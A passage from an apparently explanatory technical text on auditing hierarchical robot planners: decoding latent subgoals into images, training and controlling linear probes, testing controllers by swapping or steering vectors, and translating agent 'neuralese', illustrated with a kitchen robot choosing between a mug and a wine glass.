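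Most of the detail in the picture can't come from the planner's choice. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 98,304 bits, while the planner's code has 24. The two decoders supply the rest from what they learned in training. The detail from the goal decoder still affects the robot because it is part of the goal the controller receives, while the detail from the image decoder appears only in the picture.

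For a decoder trained with squared error, the best possible picture is an average:

$$D^*(v) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid v\,],$$

where $x$ is the camera image and $v$ the vector. Suppose $v$ contains no information about the child, who stood in the same spot in 2% of the training images. The decoder would then draw the child at 2% strength, a change of at most about 5 brightness levels out of 255. Nobody would notice it.

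A feature shared by every training image appears at full strength in the average. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder on images of a grey block and then changed the block to red. The decoded pictures could still show a grey block. A shape absent from training could likewise appear as a similar shape from the training data. This error is more dangerous than blur because the picture looks sharp and familiar. If the training data contained mugs but no wine glasses, the owner might see a mug in the gripper while the robot was reaching for a glass.

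Blur in a decoded image is also ambiguous, because either the vector lacks the detail or the decoder fails to render it. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner with several levels, each predicting further ahead than the one below in its own latent space. In images of the same scene decoded at each level, the four-legged robot's position stayed clear at the higher levels, but the pose of its legs blurred. Separate measurements confirmed that the higher-level vectors contained less information about the body, so the blur accurately reflected goals that left the legs unspecified. On object-handling tasks the higher levels discarded little information, so a blurred hand there would more likely be the decoder's fault.

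A clear picture doesn't show that the robot can reach the goal either. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) found in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* that learned models generate impossible target states, and they trained a separate evaluator to reject them. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a related problem on a real robot arm. Its planner sends latent subgoals to a lower level that searches for suitable movements. The arm picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 70% of attempts with these subgoals and 0% without them. The researchers decoded the subgoals into images for inspection and found that some were sensible steps towards the goal but beyond what the lower level could achieve. But some blurry images still showed the direction of movement or the moment of contact, which was enough to guide the arm.

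### How good is the decoder?

Director's image decoder is part of its world model. Many recent world models have no image decoder, because reconstructing every visual detail uses capacity that could go to the task. Researchers who want images from these models have to train a decoder afterwards.

In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) decoded latent vectors into images and measured the results. LePlanner uses a frozen world model that represents each image as 192 numbers. It proposes a sequence of movements, predicts the states they would lead to, and improves the sequence over three rounds. No separate planner sends commands, so the decoded images show predicted states under a plan rather than subgoals. The decoders are not used to choose actions.

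Each decoder works for only one environment, and Bansal and colleagues trained two. In TwoRooms, an agent has to pass through a doorway, and in PushT, it has to push a T-shaped block into position. They compared each decoder's error with that of always drawing the average training image:

| Decoder | Test images | Mean squared error | Error of the average image | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
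| TwoRooms | From episodes kept out of training | 0.000006 | 0.0019 | 324 times |
| PushT | Individual frames kept out of training | 0.00068 | 0.0048 | 7.1 times |
| PushT | 256 fresh frames | 0.0013 | 0.0047 | 3.7 times |

The TwoRooms decoder is nearly exact, scoring 0.9991 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity with a maximum of 1, and 54.8 decibels on PSNR, where higher means less error. The PushT decoder is good enough to locate the block, but Bansal and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the blur in its images. The PushT decoder's two scores probably differ because frames from the same episode look alike, so testing on held-out single frames is too easy.

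An average error can hide the absence of a small object. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, leaving out an object that covers 1% of the picture and differs from the background by 0.3 adds only $0.01 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0009$ to the error. That is less than the PushT decoder's error on fresh frames, so a score like that couldn't rule out that a decoder routinely omits such objects. But the same omission would raise the TwoRooms error about 150-fold.

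Bansal and colleagues compare three rows of images to separate the decoder's errors from the world model's. The first row shows the camera images. The second shows the same images after encoding and decoding, so any difference from the first row comes from the decoder. The third shows the decoded predictions. In one TwoRooms episode, the first two rows matched, but the third showed the agent stuck at the dividing wall when it had actually gone through the doorway. The real agent still reached its target after the predictions had gone wrong, finishing just within the permitted distance.

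Bansal and colleagues attribute the whole difference between the second and third rows to the world model. This assumes that the decoder is as accurate on predicted vectors as on vectors that come from real images, which the second row can't test. Write a predicted vector as $E(x) + \delta$, where $E(x)$ is the encoding of the true image and $\delta$ is the prediction error. For small errors,

$$D(E(x) + \delta) \approx D(E(x)) + J\delta,$$

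where $J$ describes how the picture responds to small changes in the vector. Training shapes $J$ only in the directions in which real images vary. In any other direction, a small $\delta$ might distort the picture badly, or leave it unchanged while changing what the controller does. In the TwoRooms episode, the predicted vectors themselves also moved far from the true ones, so the world model probably was at fault, although padding in the later steps makes the distances hard to compare.

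Other systems have the same gap. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained an image decoder on encodings of real robot video, then applied it unchanged to predicted states. Director's image decoder also learns from the world model's states, not from the goals that the planner's codes produce. Hafner and colleagues didn't score the goal images it produced.

One could score a decoded subgoal image by comparing it with the camera image taken when the controller reaches that subgoal. But if the robot fails to reach the subgoal, there is no camera image for comparison, so this test can't check the decoded images that an investigator needs most.

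## Probing the vector and testing what the controller uses

An overseer can find out whether the planner chose the mug or the wine glass by using a probe, a small model trained to predict one property from a vector. A probe doesn't need an image decoder, and it works on any vector that someone can record. But a successful probe shows only that the vector contains the information. Testing whether the controller uses it requires changing the vector and observing what the arm does.

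### How to train a probe

An engineer could build a probe for the kitchen robot in five steps:

1. Record the planner's vector $v$ at many moments in many runs.
2. Label each moment, for example $y = 1$ if the target was the mug and $y = 0$ if it was the glass. The labels must come from another source, such as a person who watched the run.
3. Set aside whole runs for testing, because moments from the same run are too alike to make a fair test.
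4. Fit one weight for each number in the vector, and a constant $b$, so that the formula below matches the labels.
5. Measure how often the probe is right on the runs set aside.

$$P(y = 1 \mid v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top v + b)}}$$

With $v = (2, 1)$, $w = (1.5, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the score $w^\top v$ is 2 and the probability of "mug" is 88%. This probe is linear, which limits what it can compute by itself. A large network might compute the target from raw details in the vector, so its success would show less about how the vector represents the target.

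When a probe predicts a number, such as the gripper's height, researchers report $R^2$, the share of variation the probe explains. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied linear probes to the VLM part of several robot models. The probes explained 81% to 100% of the variation in the arm's position, but much less of the variation in its next action. *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) describes probes that recovered the gripper's state, the hand's geometry and progress towards the subgoal from a VLA's latent reasoning.

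### What the score has to beat

A probe with 90% accuracy may have learned nothing about the planner's choice. If 90% of the recorded commands were for the mug, always predicting "mug" would be just as accurate. Several controls can rule out less obvious explanations for high accuracy.

One control is to train the same kind of probe on the camera image alone. If the robot fetches the glass only when the table is set for dinner, the image predicts the target, and so does any vector that describes the table. Only the vector probe's improvement over the image probe indicates what the vector adds. The arm's position is visible in most camera images, so recovering it from a VLM's features is weak evidence that they contain anything more.

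Random labels test whether the probe is memorising. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can fit any yes-or-no labels for up to 4,097 vectors, unless the vectors are arranged in an unusual way. The four-minute dishwasher run produced about 2,000 vectors, so if each had 4,096 numbers, a probe could fit any labelling of the whole log. For the test, the engineer gives each scene a random label, trains the probe on some recordings of each scene and tests it on others. If the probe scores 95% on random labels and 97% on real ones, it may be doing little more than recognising scenes. Hewitt and Liang proposed this kind of control for language models in 2019.

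Testing a probe on held-out tasks shows whether it has found a general property. If most grasping in the training data occurred in a dishwasher task, a probe for "about to grasp" might learn to recognise commands from that task instead. Testing it on clearing the table or packing a bag would expose this.

### Reading labels from latent actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, published a comparison that includes an image baseline. They trained a VLM on videos with written instructions to produce latent actions, learned codes for the change between frames. The codes had to predict both the next frame's visual features and the movement of 256 points in the image. A separate predictor then had to name the semantic label of a clip from LIBERO Goal, a set of simulated table-top tasks:

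| Input to the predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First frame | 31.0% |
| First frame repeated ten times | 32.6% |
| First frame and nine LAPA latent actions | 64.1% |
| First frame and nine CoMo latent actions | 71.2% |
| First frame and nine later frames | 80.4% |
| First frame and nine CARE latent actions | 84.2% |

The repeated frame shows that a longer input alone doesn't help. LAPA's codes add about 33 points to the first frame, and CARE's add 53. CARE's codes also beat the real later frames, although codes computed from a video can't contain more information than the video. One explanation is that the codes put the information in a form the predictor can use more easily.

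But CARE's VLM also receives the written instruction when it produces the codes, so some of the label could come from the text instead of the movement. Shi and colleagues don't report a version without the instruction. In a different test, which measured how well the codes predict the robot's real actions, CARE had the lowest error on three of four task sets and CoMo had the lowest on the fourth.

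These vectors are latent actions learned from video, not commands that a deployed planner sent to a controller. The results show that such vectors can contain recognisable information about a task, but not how much an overseer could read from Helix's vectors or whether a controller would use the information the predictor found.

### Decodable information can be unused

Suppose a robot arm's controller computes its movement from a two-number vector as $a = 3v_1 + 0 \cdot v_2$, and the planner sets $v_2$ to 1 when a child is near the dishwasher and to 0 otherwise. A probe would detect the child perfectly from $v_2$, but the arm would move the same way whether $v_2$ was 0 or 1.

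A probe can find information in the subgoal vector that the controller doesn't use. If a linear layer compresses a vector of 4,096 numbers to 512 before the controller uses it, at least 3,584 independent directions have no effect on later computation, but a probe trained on the full vector can still use them. An auditor should therefore also train the probe on the layer's output, though the controller might ignore information there too.

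*The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) separates the two kinds of content formally. For a robot's input $X$, the demonstrator's action $A$ and the latent interface $Z$, $I(Z; A)$ measures what $Z$ contains about the action, and $I(Z; X \mid A)$ measures what else it contains about the input. The paper treats the second quantity as noise that makes the controller harder to train. By this definition, information about a child's presence would be noise if the child didn't change the demonstrated movement, even though an overseer would want that information.

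### Encoded and ignored

The clearest demonstration in robots comes from Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. The four models were $\pi_{0.5}$, an openly available VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn from predicting video. All of them mostly went for the object in the original instruction:

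| Setting and model | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes on the two VLAs' internal representations of the instruction. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. Each simulated scene contained six objects and each object served as the target, so the probes couldn't have identified the target from the scene alone. When the arm went to the glass instead of the requested mug, an overseer relying on such a probe would still have read "mug".

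Unsurprisingly, the probes could find the object's name in the representation of a sentence that contained it, but this doesn't show whether the name affected the action. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a layerwise readout, which converts the action generator's intermediate states into actions as if they were final. For each layer and each step of the generator, they measured the squared difference between the actions predicted under the original instruction and under a changed one. Random sentences generally changed the predictions most, naming another object in the scene changed them less, and naming an object that wasn't there changed them least. The instruction therefore affected the movement but rarely redirected it to another object. The readout measures the size of a change, but not whether it points towards the requested object.

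Success rates were also only partly sensitive to the instruction. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a random sentence, $\pi_{0.5}$ still completed the original task 64.9% of the time in scenes with one usual target. On LIBERO Goal, where the scene does not determine the task, its success rate fell from 98% to 11.7%.

A likely reason is that the training data paired each scene with one task. If the mug is the target whenever a particular counter appears, a model can learn the right movement from the counter without relying much on the word "mug". Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the representations of instructions group more by scene and less by target, which fits this explanation, though they don't claim to have established the cause.

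Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found the same gap in five VLAs. Linear probes identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy, but most of the models relied on the prompt only when the scene left the task unclear. When told not to do a task, $\pi_{0.5}$ did it in 29 of 30 attempts.

### Changing the vector

To test whether the controller uses a vector, an engineer can change it and leave everything else alone. There are several ways to do this:

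| Change | What a different movement shows | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in the vector from another scene | The controller responds to something that differs between the scenes | Pairs of scenes that differ in one respect |
| Replace the vector with an average | The controller needs something specific to this command | Other replacements, such as a random recorded vector |
| Move the vector along a direction, $v + \alpha d$ | The controller responds to whatever $d$ represents | A random direction of the same length |

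The controller may never have received a zero vector in training, so a failure when the vector is set to zero might only show that the input was unfamiliar. For this reason, *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends averages instead of zeros when testing which parts of an image or instruction a VLA uses. But an average can also be unfamiliar. For example, the average of the commands for grasping a mug on the left and a mug on the right may be a command to grasp the empty counter between them.

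Many controllers generate movements from random noise, so two runs with the same vector differ slightly. The engineer should therefore use the same noise with both vectors, and judge the size of the change in movement by comparing it with the usual variation from noise.

A test is harder to interpret when changing the vector leaves the robot's movement the same. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced the latent vectors that four visual question-answering models produce while reasoning. In every model, at least one uninformative replacement left accuracy roughly the same. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that removing such vectors lowered performance for some language models and tasks but not others. It also notes that a network may have several routes to the same answer, so a vector may still influence the network when present, even if the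 network can do without it. A robot that receives the instruction both directly and through the planner has two such routes.

### A readable plan with almost no effect

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, turned these ideas into a measurement. They adapted $\pi_{0.5}$ into a hierarchy whose planner sends waypoints. Each waypoint gives a target position, a gripper state and a duration. The controller also receives the images and the instruction. Their sensitivity measure is

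$$S = \frac{\text{median}\,\lVert \pi(q + \delta;\, \epsilon) - \pi(q;\, \epsilon) \rVert}{\text{median}\,\lVert \pi(q;\, \epsilon') - \pi(q;\, \epsilon) \rVert},$$

where $q$ is the target position, $\delta$ the change to it, and $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ two samples of noise. The top line is the change in movement caused by the new target, and the bottom line is the change caused by noise. A second measure, utility, is the drop in task success when the researchers erase the targets during real attempts. To erase a target, they replaced it with the arm's current position.

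In the basic version, erasing the target changed the movement by only 0.6% as much as new noise did, and success on long tasks stayed at 91%. Swapping the main camera image changed the movement 2.81 times as much as new noise did, and swapping the instruction changed it 1.58 times as much. The arm barely used the waypoints, so although people could read them, they were a poor guide to what the robot was following, as in the studies of robots whose written reasoning contradicts their movements.

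A controller can also depend on the plan too much. Xie and colleagues fed the target into every layer of the controller, with these results:

| Version | Sensitivity to the target | Success with the plan intact | Drop when targets are erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.6% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Target in every layer | 348% | 15% | 14 points |
| Target in every layer, with limits | 42.6% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

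The second version had the highest sensitivity and utility but failed most of its tasks. In training, the distance to the target roughly equals the sum of the movements the controller has to predict, so the controller could get the right answers from the target and pay little attention to the camera. Its response to a changed image fell to 27% of the basic version's. The final version limits this shortcut by adding noise to the target in training, dropping the target 15% of the time, and shutting off the extra route while the controller refines the details of a movement.

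Because $S$ is a ratio, it also rises when a controller's noise has less effect. Noise caused a change of 0.118 in the basic version and 0.074 in the second, so the absolute changes from erasing the target were about 0.0007 and 0.26. The second is still several hundred times larger, but an auditor comparing two robots should ask for both $S$ and the absolute change.

The measure does not require a readable command. An engineer could calculate $S$ for a subgoal vector by replacing it with an average or the vector for another object. Xie and colleagues tested only waypoints and trained each version once.

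### Swapping what passes from planner to controller

Few researchers have run such tests on the interface itself, and no published study appears to combine controlled probes with interventions on the single vector of a system like Helix or HiRT. The closest is *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), which covers $\pi_{0.5}$, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. In these models, a VLM passes features to an action generator through connections at many layers. The researchers copied the features at one or more connections from one run into another and compared the resulting paths of the arm:

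$$E = \frac{(p_1 - p_0) \cdot (p_2 - p_0)}{\lVert p_2 - p_0 \rVert^2}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the original path, $p_1$ is the path after the swap, and $p_2$ is the path the robot takes when the instruction names the other object. If the two objects are 10 centimetres apart and the swap moves the arm 5 centimetres towards the other object, $E$ is 0.5. Movement at right angles to the line between the objects doesn't change $E$.

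Most connections had little influence. In MolmoBot, swapping the features at layer 24 alone moved the arm more than half the way, and swapping them at three neighbouring layers moved it almost 70% of the way. In $\pi_{0.5}$, swapping the features at the best single connection moved the arm over 35% of the way, and swapping them at the best three moved it over 70%. The corresponding figures for MolmoAct2 were nearly 30% and over 40%.

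The researchers then used three kinds of swap to find out what these features represent. Suppose the robot has been told to take the mug on the left, with the glass on the right:

| Features come from a run in which | If they encode a place | If they encode an object's name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glass is on the left and is the target | Arm stays left | Arm goes right | Stayed left, $E$ within 0.022 of zero |
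| The scene is the same and the glass is the target | Arm goes right | Arm goes right | Moved right |
| The mug is on the right and is the target | Arm goes right | Arm stays left | Moved right |

The pattern is consistent with the features encoding the target's place. But swapping the features would produce the same pattern if they held the object's name and the layout separately and the action generator combined them. To test this, the researchers swapped only the image features, only the object's name or only the text inside the VLM. At the important layers, these partial swaps also had almost no effect when the target's place stayed the same. Earlier layers held the name by itself, and changing it there sent the arm to the other object.

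An auditor of these models could therefore try to read a position from the command, mark it on the camera image and see which object is there. If the mark fell on the wine glass, the error would have happened before the controller. The command alone wouldn't show whether the planner had mistaken the glass for a mug or misunderstood the request. To find that out, the auditor would have to probe the VLM's earlier layers.

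A further experiment makes this result more convincing. A version of MolmoBot trained with only three of its 36 connections, chosen from the swap results, succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated attempts, against 46.9% for the full model. After the same amount of retraining, a version that kept only layer 12, which had little influence in the swaps, reached 17.8%, compared with 44.5% for one that kept only layer 24. An auditor of the three-connection model would have far fewer features to record. The swaps covered only the first moment of each task, with 13 pairs of objects and two positions, so the features might represent something else during a grasp.

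Grant and colleagues also found that the activations encoded places rather than objects. They used a more drastic swap, recording activations from one task and writing them into the action generator at every step of another. With $\pi_{0.5}$, the arm followed the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of clear cases. A real arm did so in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random changes of the same size almost never had this effect. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts and closed its gripper on empty air or another block.

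These results are less informative about the planner's command because the researchers overwrote the last two of the action generator's 18 layers, which are so close to the output that the swap may amount to replaying the recorded movements. In SmolVLA, a smaller model, the recorded task determined the robot's behavior in 78.6% of cases when they swapped the action generator's activations, but in only 25.6% when they swapped the VLM's.

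When the vectors represent states, an engineer can bypass the planner and send the lower level encodings of states known to be good. *Mind the Gap* (2026) did this with a hierarchical planner that pushes a block to a target. The lower level succeeded 73.3% of the time when it received encodings of states from successful recordings instead of generated subgoals, and the paper concluded that the planner's subgoals were the main problem. This test is useful for diagnosing a failure, but it needs an encoder that can turn a known good state into a command.

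### Finding and steering features

Researchers have published more on steering features inside VLAs, mostly to change how a robot behaves. Grant and colleagues review experiments that changed an arm's speed, lifting height and grasp, and its choice of object when the prompt was empty.

A linear probe can provide the direction to steer in. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses probes to keep a feature within set limits. If the probe's reading $w^\top h + b$ for an activation $h$ exceeds a limit $\xi_{\max}$, the smallest change that brings it back is

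$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h + b - \xi_{\max}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

With $w = (3, 4)$, a reading of 1.5 and a limit of 1, the correction subtracts $(0.06, 0.08)$, which lowers the probe's reading to exactly 1. The arm may not slow down, because the controller may not use that direction, so the engineer still has to measure the arm's speed.

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to find directions. They rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, and researchers can then try to name those features. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes how to build a steering direction from them. The method averages each feature's value over two groups of examples and subtracts one average from the other. It then discards features that are too rare or don't separate the groups, and converts the remaining differences back into a direction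 in the original space.

A sparse autoencoder can capture nearly all the variation in an activation and still lose information the controller needs. When Grant and colleagues averaged $\pi_{0.5}$'s features over the 50 steps of a planned movement, the reconstruction explained more than 95% of the variation, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. They attribute the drop to losing the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. Removing a single feature often had no effect, probably because several features carried the same information.

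The best layer for reading a subgoal may also differ from the best layer for changing it. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* found that linear probes could identify the agent's current subgoal from the middle of the network to its final layers, but steering worked best in the middle. The paper suggests that the later layers are already translating the subgoal into individual actions, so an auditor who found a clear subgoal near the output might be unable to correct it there.

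### A plan that the controller needs

In *Reasoning as a Distribution*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a short plan vector, the Generative Plan Latent, that people can steer. It represents a decision, such as which of two cubes to pick up. A small network takes the features of a frozen vision-language-action model, $\pi_0$, as input and generates each plan by gradually transforming random noise. A second component converts the chosen plan into eight extra inputs for the controller.

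To request a particular cube, they trained a classifier $q$ to predict the choice $y$ from a half-finished plan $z_t$, then used it to adjust each step:

$$u_{\text{guided}} = u(z_t, t, c) + \lambda\, \nabla_{z_t} \log q(y \mid z_t, t, c).$$

Here $u$ is the generator's own next step, $c$ the VLA's features and $\lambda$ the strength of the adjustment. The classifier works as a probe, and the adjustment tests whether the information it detects affects the arm. As Cercola and colleagues increased $\lambda$, the share of attempts in which the robot went for the requested cube rose from 0.48 to 0.94. Guiding $\pi_0$'s movements directly in the same way gave no reliable improvement. They think this is because the decision is explicit in the plan but spread over many numbers and time steps in a movement.

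In this work, a plan is addressable if someone can sample different valid choices, select one, and use results to change which choices the robot prefers, without retraining the VLA. Generating a range of plans instead of one made this possible. In a test with two valid ways to grasp an object, a network that predicted the average always produced a useless diagonal grasp. A network that committed to one option produced a valid grasp 97% of the time but never offered the other. The generator found both in every layout, though 14% of its plans were invalid.

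The controller also has to need the plan. Cercola and colleagues measure how far its other inputs already determine the decision with

$$\tilde R = 1 - \frac{H(y \mid c)}{\ln m},$$

where $m$ is the number of options and $H(y \mid c)$ is the error, measured as cross-entropy, of a probe that predicts the decision from those inputs. If the probe can only guess, $\tilde R$ is 0 and the plan supplies the whole decision. If the probe is always right and certain, $\tilde R$ is 1 and the plan is redundant. With two options, a score of 0.47 means that the probe typically gives the correct one a probability of about 69%.

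One experiment changed only the training demonstrations. In the original demonstrations, the scene partly predicted which bowl the robot would move ($\tilde R = 0.47$). Replacing them with pairs that showed both choices in the same scene brought $\tilde R$ to 0, and the difference between requesting a choice and requesting its opposite rose from 0.19 to 0.65. Another experiment hid the target partway through a task. Keeping an earlier plan then raised success by up to 36 percentage points over the original $\pi_0$, because the controller could no longer find the answer in the image.

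This principle would also explain the other failures. The robots that Jiang and colleagues tested had mostly learned from scenes with one usual target, and Xie and colleagues' controller could work out its movements from the images and instruction. Neither needed to rely much on the words or the waypoints. To make the kitchen robot follow its commands, a designer should therefore include demonstrations in which the same counter, mug and glass lead to different actions depending only on the command.

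Most of these plans used coordinates the researchers had designed by hand. When an autoencoder instead learned a two-number plan from recorded movements, guidance raised the share of correct choices from 0.50 to 0.78. Sending the controller the encoded correct path gave 0.92, so much of the remaining error came from the plan generator. People can therefore steer a learned plan even if they can't read its numbers, provided they have labelled examples for the classifier. All the experiments took place in simulation. In the bowl experiment, adding the plan inputs lowered the rate of successful grasps by 27 percentage points, even after the new demonstrations had made the plan necessary.

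## What counts as a correct translation of a vector

A probe predicts only what an engineer trained it to predict. If its labels are "mug" and "wine glass", it will output one of those labels even when the planner has sent the arm to get a knife. A translation into ordinary sentences could cover any command, but someone has to decide which sentence is right, since "pick up the mug" and "move left and close the gripper" might both fit the same movement.

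*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) gave the first precise statement of this problem. The paper calls the vectors that learned agents send each other "neuralese". Its agents are equal partners, unlike a planner and a controller. At each step, an agent receives an observation and its partner's last message, then chooses an action and a new message of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars that can't see each other must reach their goals without colliding. The cars might be exchanging coordinates or only signalling when they enter and leave an intersection, and nobody can tell which from the numbers.

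### Why there is no parallel text

Machine translation usually learns from documents that exist in two languages. No such documents exist for English and neuralese, because nobody speaks both. Pairing the messages that people and agents send in the same situations could instead produce wrong translations, because people and agents may use different strategies. In their slides, Andreas and colleagues give an example in which a person says "not sure" about a difficult formula and the agent says "yes". A translator trained on such pairs would learn to translate the agent's "yes" as "not sure".

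The same could happen in the kitchen. Suppose a person standing in for the planner says "careful" whenever there is glass on the counter, while the real planner sends exact grasping positions. Pairing the person's messages with the planner's would translate many different positions as "careful".

Shared situations can replace parallel text when both sides talk about them in the same way. In *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents with different native languages to describe images to each other, without any image captioned in both languages. For 500 common concepts, the agents' first choice of translation was correct 56% of the time, against 53% for the best method that only compared images. But people had labelled the images for the same purpose in both languages, so their strategies differed little. The agents also exchanged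 discrete symbols rather than vectors.

### The same belief or the same action

Andreas and colleagues compare two standards for a translation. A belief-preserving translation leads the receiver to the same belief about the sender's situation as the original message. An action-preserving translation leads the receiver to do the same thing. The two can conflict, as a small game with three shapes shows:

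| Shape | Size | Word in the precise language | Word in the coarse language |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with few sides | Large | Its own name | "few" |
| Hexagon | Large | "hexagon" | "many" |
| Another with many sides | Small | Its own name | "many" |

The sender knows the shape, and the receiver must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. Suppose the sender says "hexagon" and the receiver understands only the coarse language. If the translation is "many", the receiver correctly believes that the shape has many sides, but has to guess which lever to pull and is right half the time. If the translation is "few", the receiver always pulls the correct lever, but falsely believes that the shape has few sides.

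An auditor investigating the planner should prefer a translation that is true but vague over one that only preserves the robot's action. Suppose the kitchen robot slows down when a child is near and also when it carries a full mug, and the only phrases available are "the mug is full" and "someone is in the kitchen". When the planner's vector indicates a child, an action-preserving translator could choose "the mug is full" because that phrase produces the right speed. The auditor would then look for a full mug and never learn that the planner had detected the child. The phrase "someone is in the kitchen" is vaguer than the vector, but it is true and would lead the auditor to look for a person.

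An owner with a hand on the stop button mainly needs to know where the arm will go. A belief-preserving translation isn't enough to predict this, because it depends on when the planner sends a vector, not on how the controller responds. Like a probe, it can correctly indicate that a child is present even if the controller ignores that information. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts older measures of signalling and listening to the vectors that language models exchange. An auditor needs a test of this kind as well as a translation.

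### The distance between two beliefs

Write $x_a$ for what the sender observes, $x_b$ for what the receiver observes and $z$ for the message. The receiver's belief about the sender's situation follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\,p(x_a', x_b)}.$$

This works for a sentence and for a vector, so one can compare them. The distance from a message $z$ to a candidate translation $z'$ is

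$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\beta(z, X_b)\,\Vert\,\beta(z', X_b)\big) \mid z, z'\right], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\beta \Vert \beta') = \sum_{x_a} \beta(x_a) \log \frac{\beta(x_a)}{\beta'(x_a)}.$$

The distance is zero when the two beliefs are identical. Suppose a vector makes it 90% likely that the mug is the right target and 10% likely that it is the glass. Three candidate sentences might compare as follows:

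| Sentence | Belief: mug, glass | Distance from the vector |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the mug" | 80%, 20% | 0.037 |
| "Pick up something" | 50%, 50% | 0.37 |
| "Pick up the glass" | 10%, 90% | 1.76 |

The translator picks the sentence with the smallest distance. In the shapes game, "many" is 0.69 from "hexagon", while "few" is infinitely far away because it rules out a hexagon.

Real situations are too numerous to sum over, so Andreas and colleagues estimate the distance from random samples. For each sampled situation, they draw other situations the sender might have been in and compare how strongly the two messages favour each one. They repeat this for every phrase on a list taken from human players.

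This method can find the right phrase even if few people use it, whereas a translator based on frequency would favour whatever most people said. For example, some drivers might report their position on the map and others their position relative to something else. If the agents' messages exactly match one group's messages, and the groups share no phrases, the translator will use only that group's phrases.

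### A bound on the cost of translation

A belief-preserving translation also limits how much reward the receiver can lose. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the distance is at most $D$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward with translation}] \ge \mathbb{E}[\text{reward with the original message}] - \sqrt{2D}.$$

With $D = 0.02$, the loss is at most 0.2. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between the two beliefs to $\sqrt{D/2}$, or 0.1, so the expected reward of any action differs by at most 0.1 between them. In the worst case, the receiver overrates a poor action by 0.1 and underrates the best one by 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.2.

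The bound becomes useless at $D = 0.5$, where it reaches 1, the whole range of rewards. If a vector picks out one of two equally likely situations and the sentence leaves both open, the distance is already 0.69. The actual loss may still be small, since both situations might call for the same action, but the bound doesn't account for this.

For a robot, the bound applies to a receiver that gets the translated sentence instead of the vector, such as a person or a controller that follows text. The bound's assumptions fit a simple game better than a robot's work in a kitchen.

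The receiver must be rational, meaning that it chooses the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. Most robot controllers instead imitate demonstrations. The robots that Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested usually chose the familiar object regardless of the instruction. A controller that does this could receive a perfect translation and still pick up the wrong object.

Both beliefs must start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities for each situation. In a game, the designers know these probabilities, but a robot may move from a laboratory to a bar, where they could be different. Suppose the planner sends a certain vector in 90% of moments when the mug is the right target and 10% of moments when the glass is. If the two targets are equally common in the laboratory, the mug is 90% likely when the vector is sent. In a bar where glasses are the target nine times as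 often as mugs, the mug is only 50% likely, so a translation worked out in the laboratory could be wrong there.

The calculation requires knowing $p(z \mid x_a)$, the probability of each message in each situation. Andreas and colleagues added noise to the agents' vectors, which helped training and made this probability easier to estimate. They then trained a separate model to estimate it without using the agent's memory. For a kitchen planner, such an estimate would leave out anything the planner remembers but can no longer observe, such as having already washed the mug.

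Translation also requires data from people. The researchers recorded 382 driving games with over 2,000 messages, each one to three words long. To collect similar data for a kitchen, people would have to take the planner's place, as a person did in the experiment by Chen, Bhatia and colleagues. A vision-language model could supply more sentences at less cost, but the translations would then depend on how that model uses words.

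Another problem is that the average in $q$ gives most weight to situations in which both the vector and the sentence are likely. Suppose the planner sends the same vector whether or not a child is beside the dishwasher, but people rarely say "pick up the mug" when a child is there. Situations with a child then get little weight, so the sentence could be badly misleading in them and still score well. The proof replaces this weighting with how often the receiver encounters each situation. That is valid if the receiver's observations don't depend on the messages, but in a kitchen the planner and the controller may both see the child on camera.

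### How well the translations worked

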